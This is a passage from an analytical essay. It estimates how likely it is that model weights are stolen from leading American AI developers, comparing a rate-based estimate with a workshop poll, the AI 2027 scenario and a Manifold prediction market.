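The four-step estimate also gives a probability for the same question. Suppose four American developers each face the middle rate of 3.6% a year from April 2025, when Dean published the forecast, to the end of 2029. That is about 19 firm-years, so the chance of at least one theft is 1 − exp(−0.036 × 19), or about 50%. A 90% chance would require a rate of about 12% a year, which is within the combined range. The poll is compatible with the estimate, though it suggests a higher rate than the middle case. People who attend such workshops may be more worried than other experts, but they may also know about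 incidents that never became public. They could have been thinking of theft by insiders as well as by hackers.

In the *AI 2027* scenario, China steals the leading American model in early 2027, and Dean expects the American government to find out within a month. That would be fast compared with Microsoft, which didn't discover the theft of its signing key for about two years, and possibly seven.

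A prediction market on Manifold resolves "yes" only if OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta discloses before 2027 that it believes a cyberattack led to the theft of model weights. The attacker doesn't have to be a state, and a theft that stays secret doesn't count. In May 2026 the market's probability was 41%.

That price implies an implausibly high rate of theft. With four developers and nearly eight months left, it amounts to about 0.2 announcements per developer per year. If one theft in ten became public, hackers would be stealing weights from each developer about twice a year. The market was also small enough that an order for 78 units of play money moved the price from 43.3% to 39.6%. The automated trader that placed the order put the chance at 18%.

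The market's outcome will also be weak evidence about state theft. If each developer's true rate were 3.6% a year and one theft in ten became public, the chance of an announced state theft in those eight months would be about 1%.
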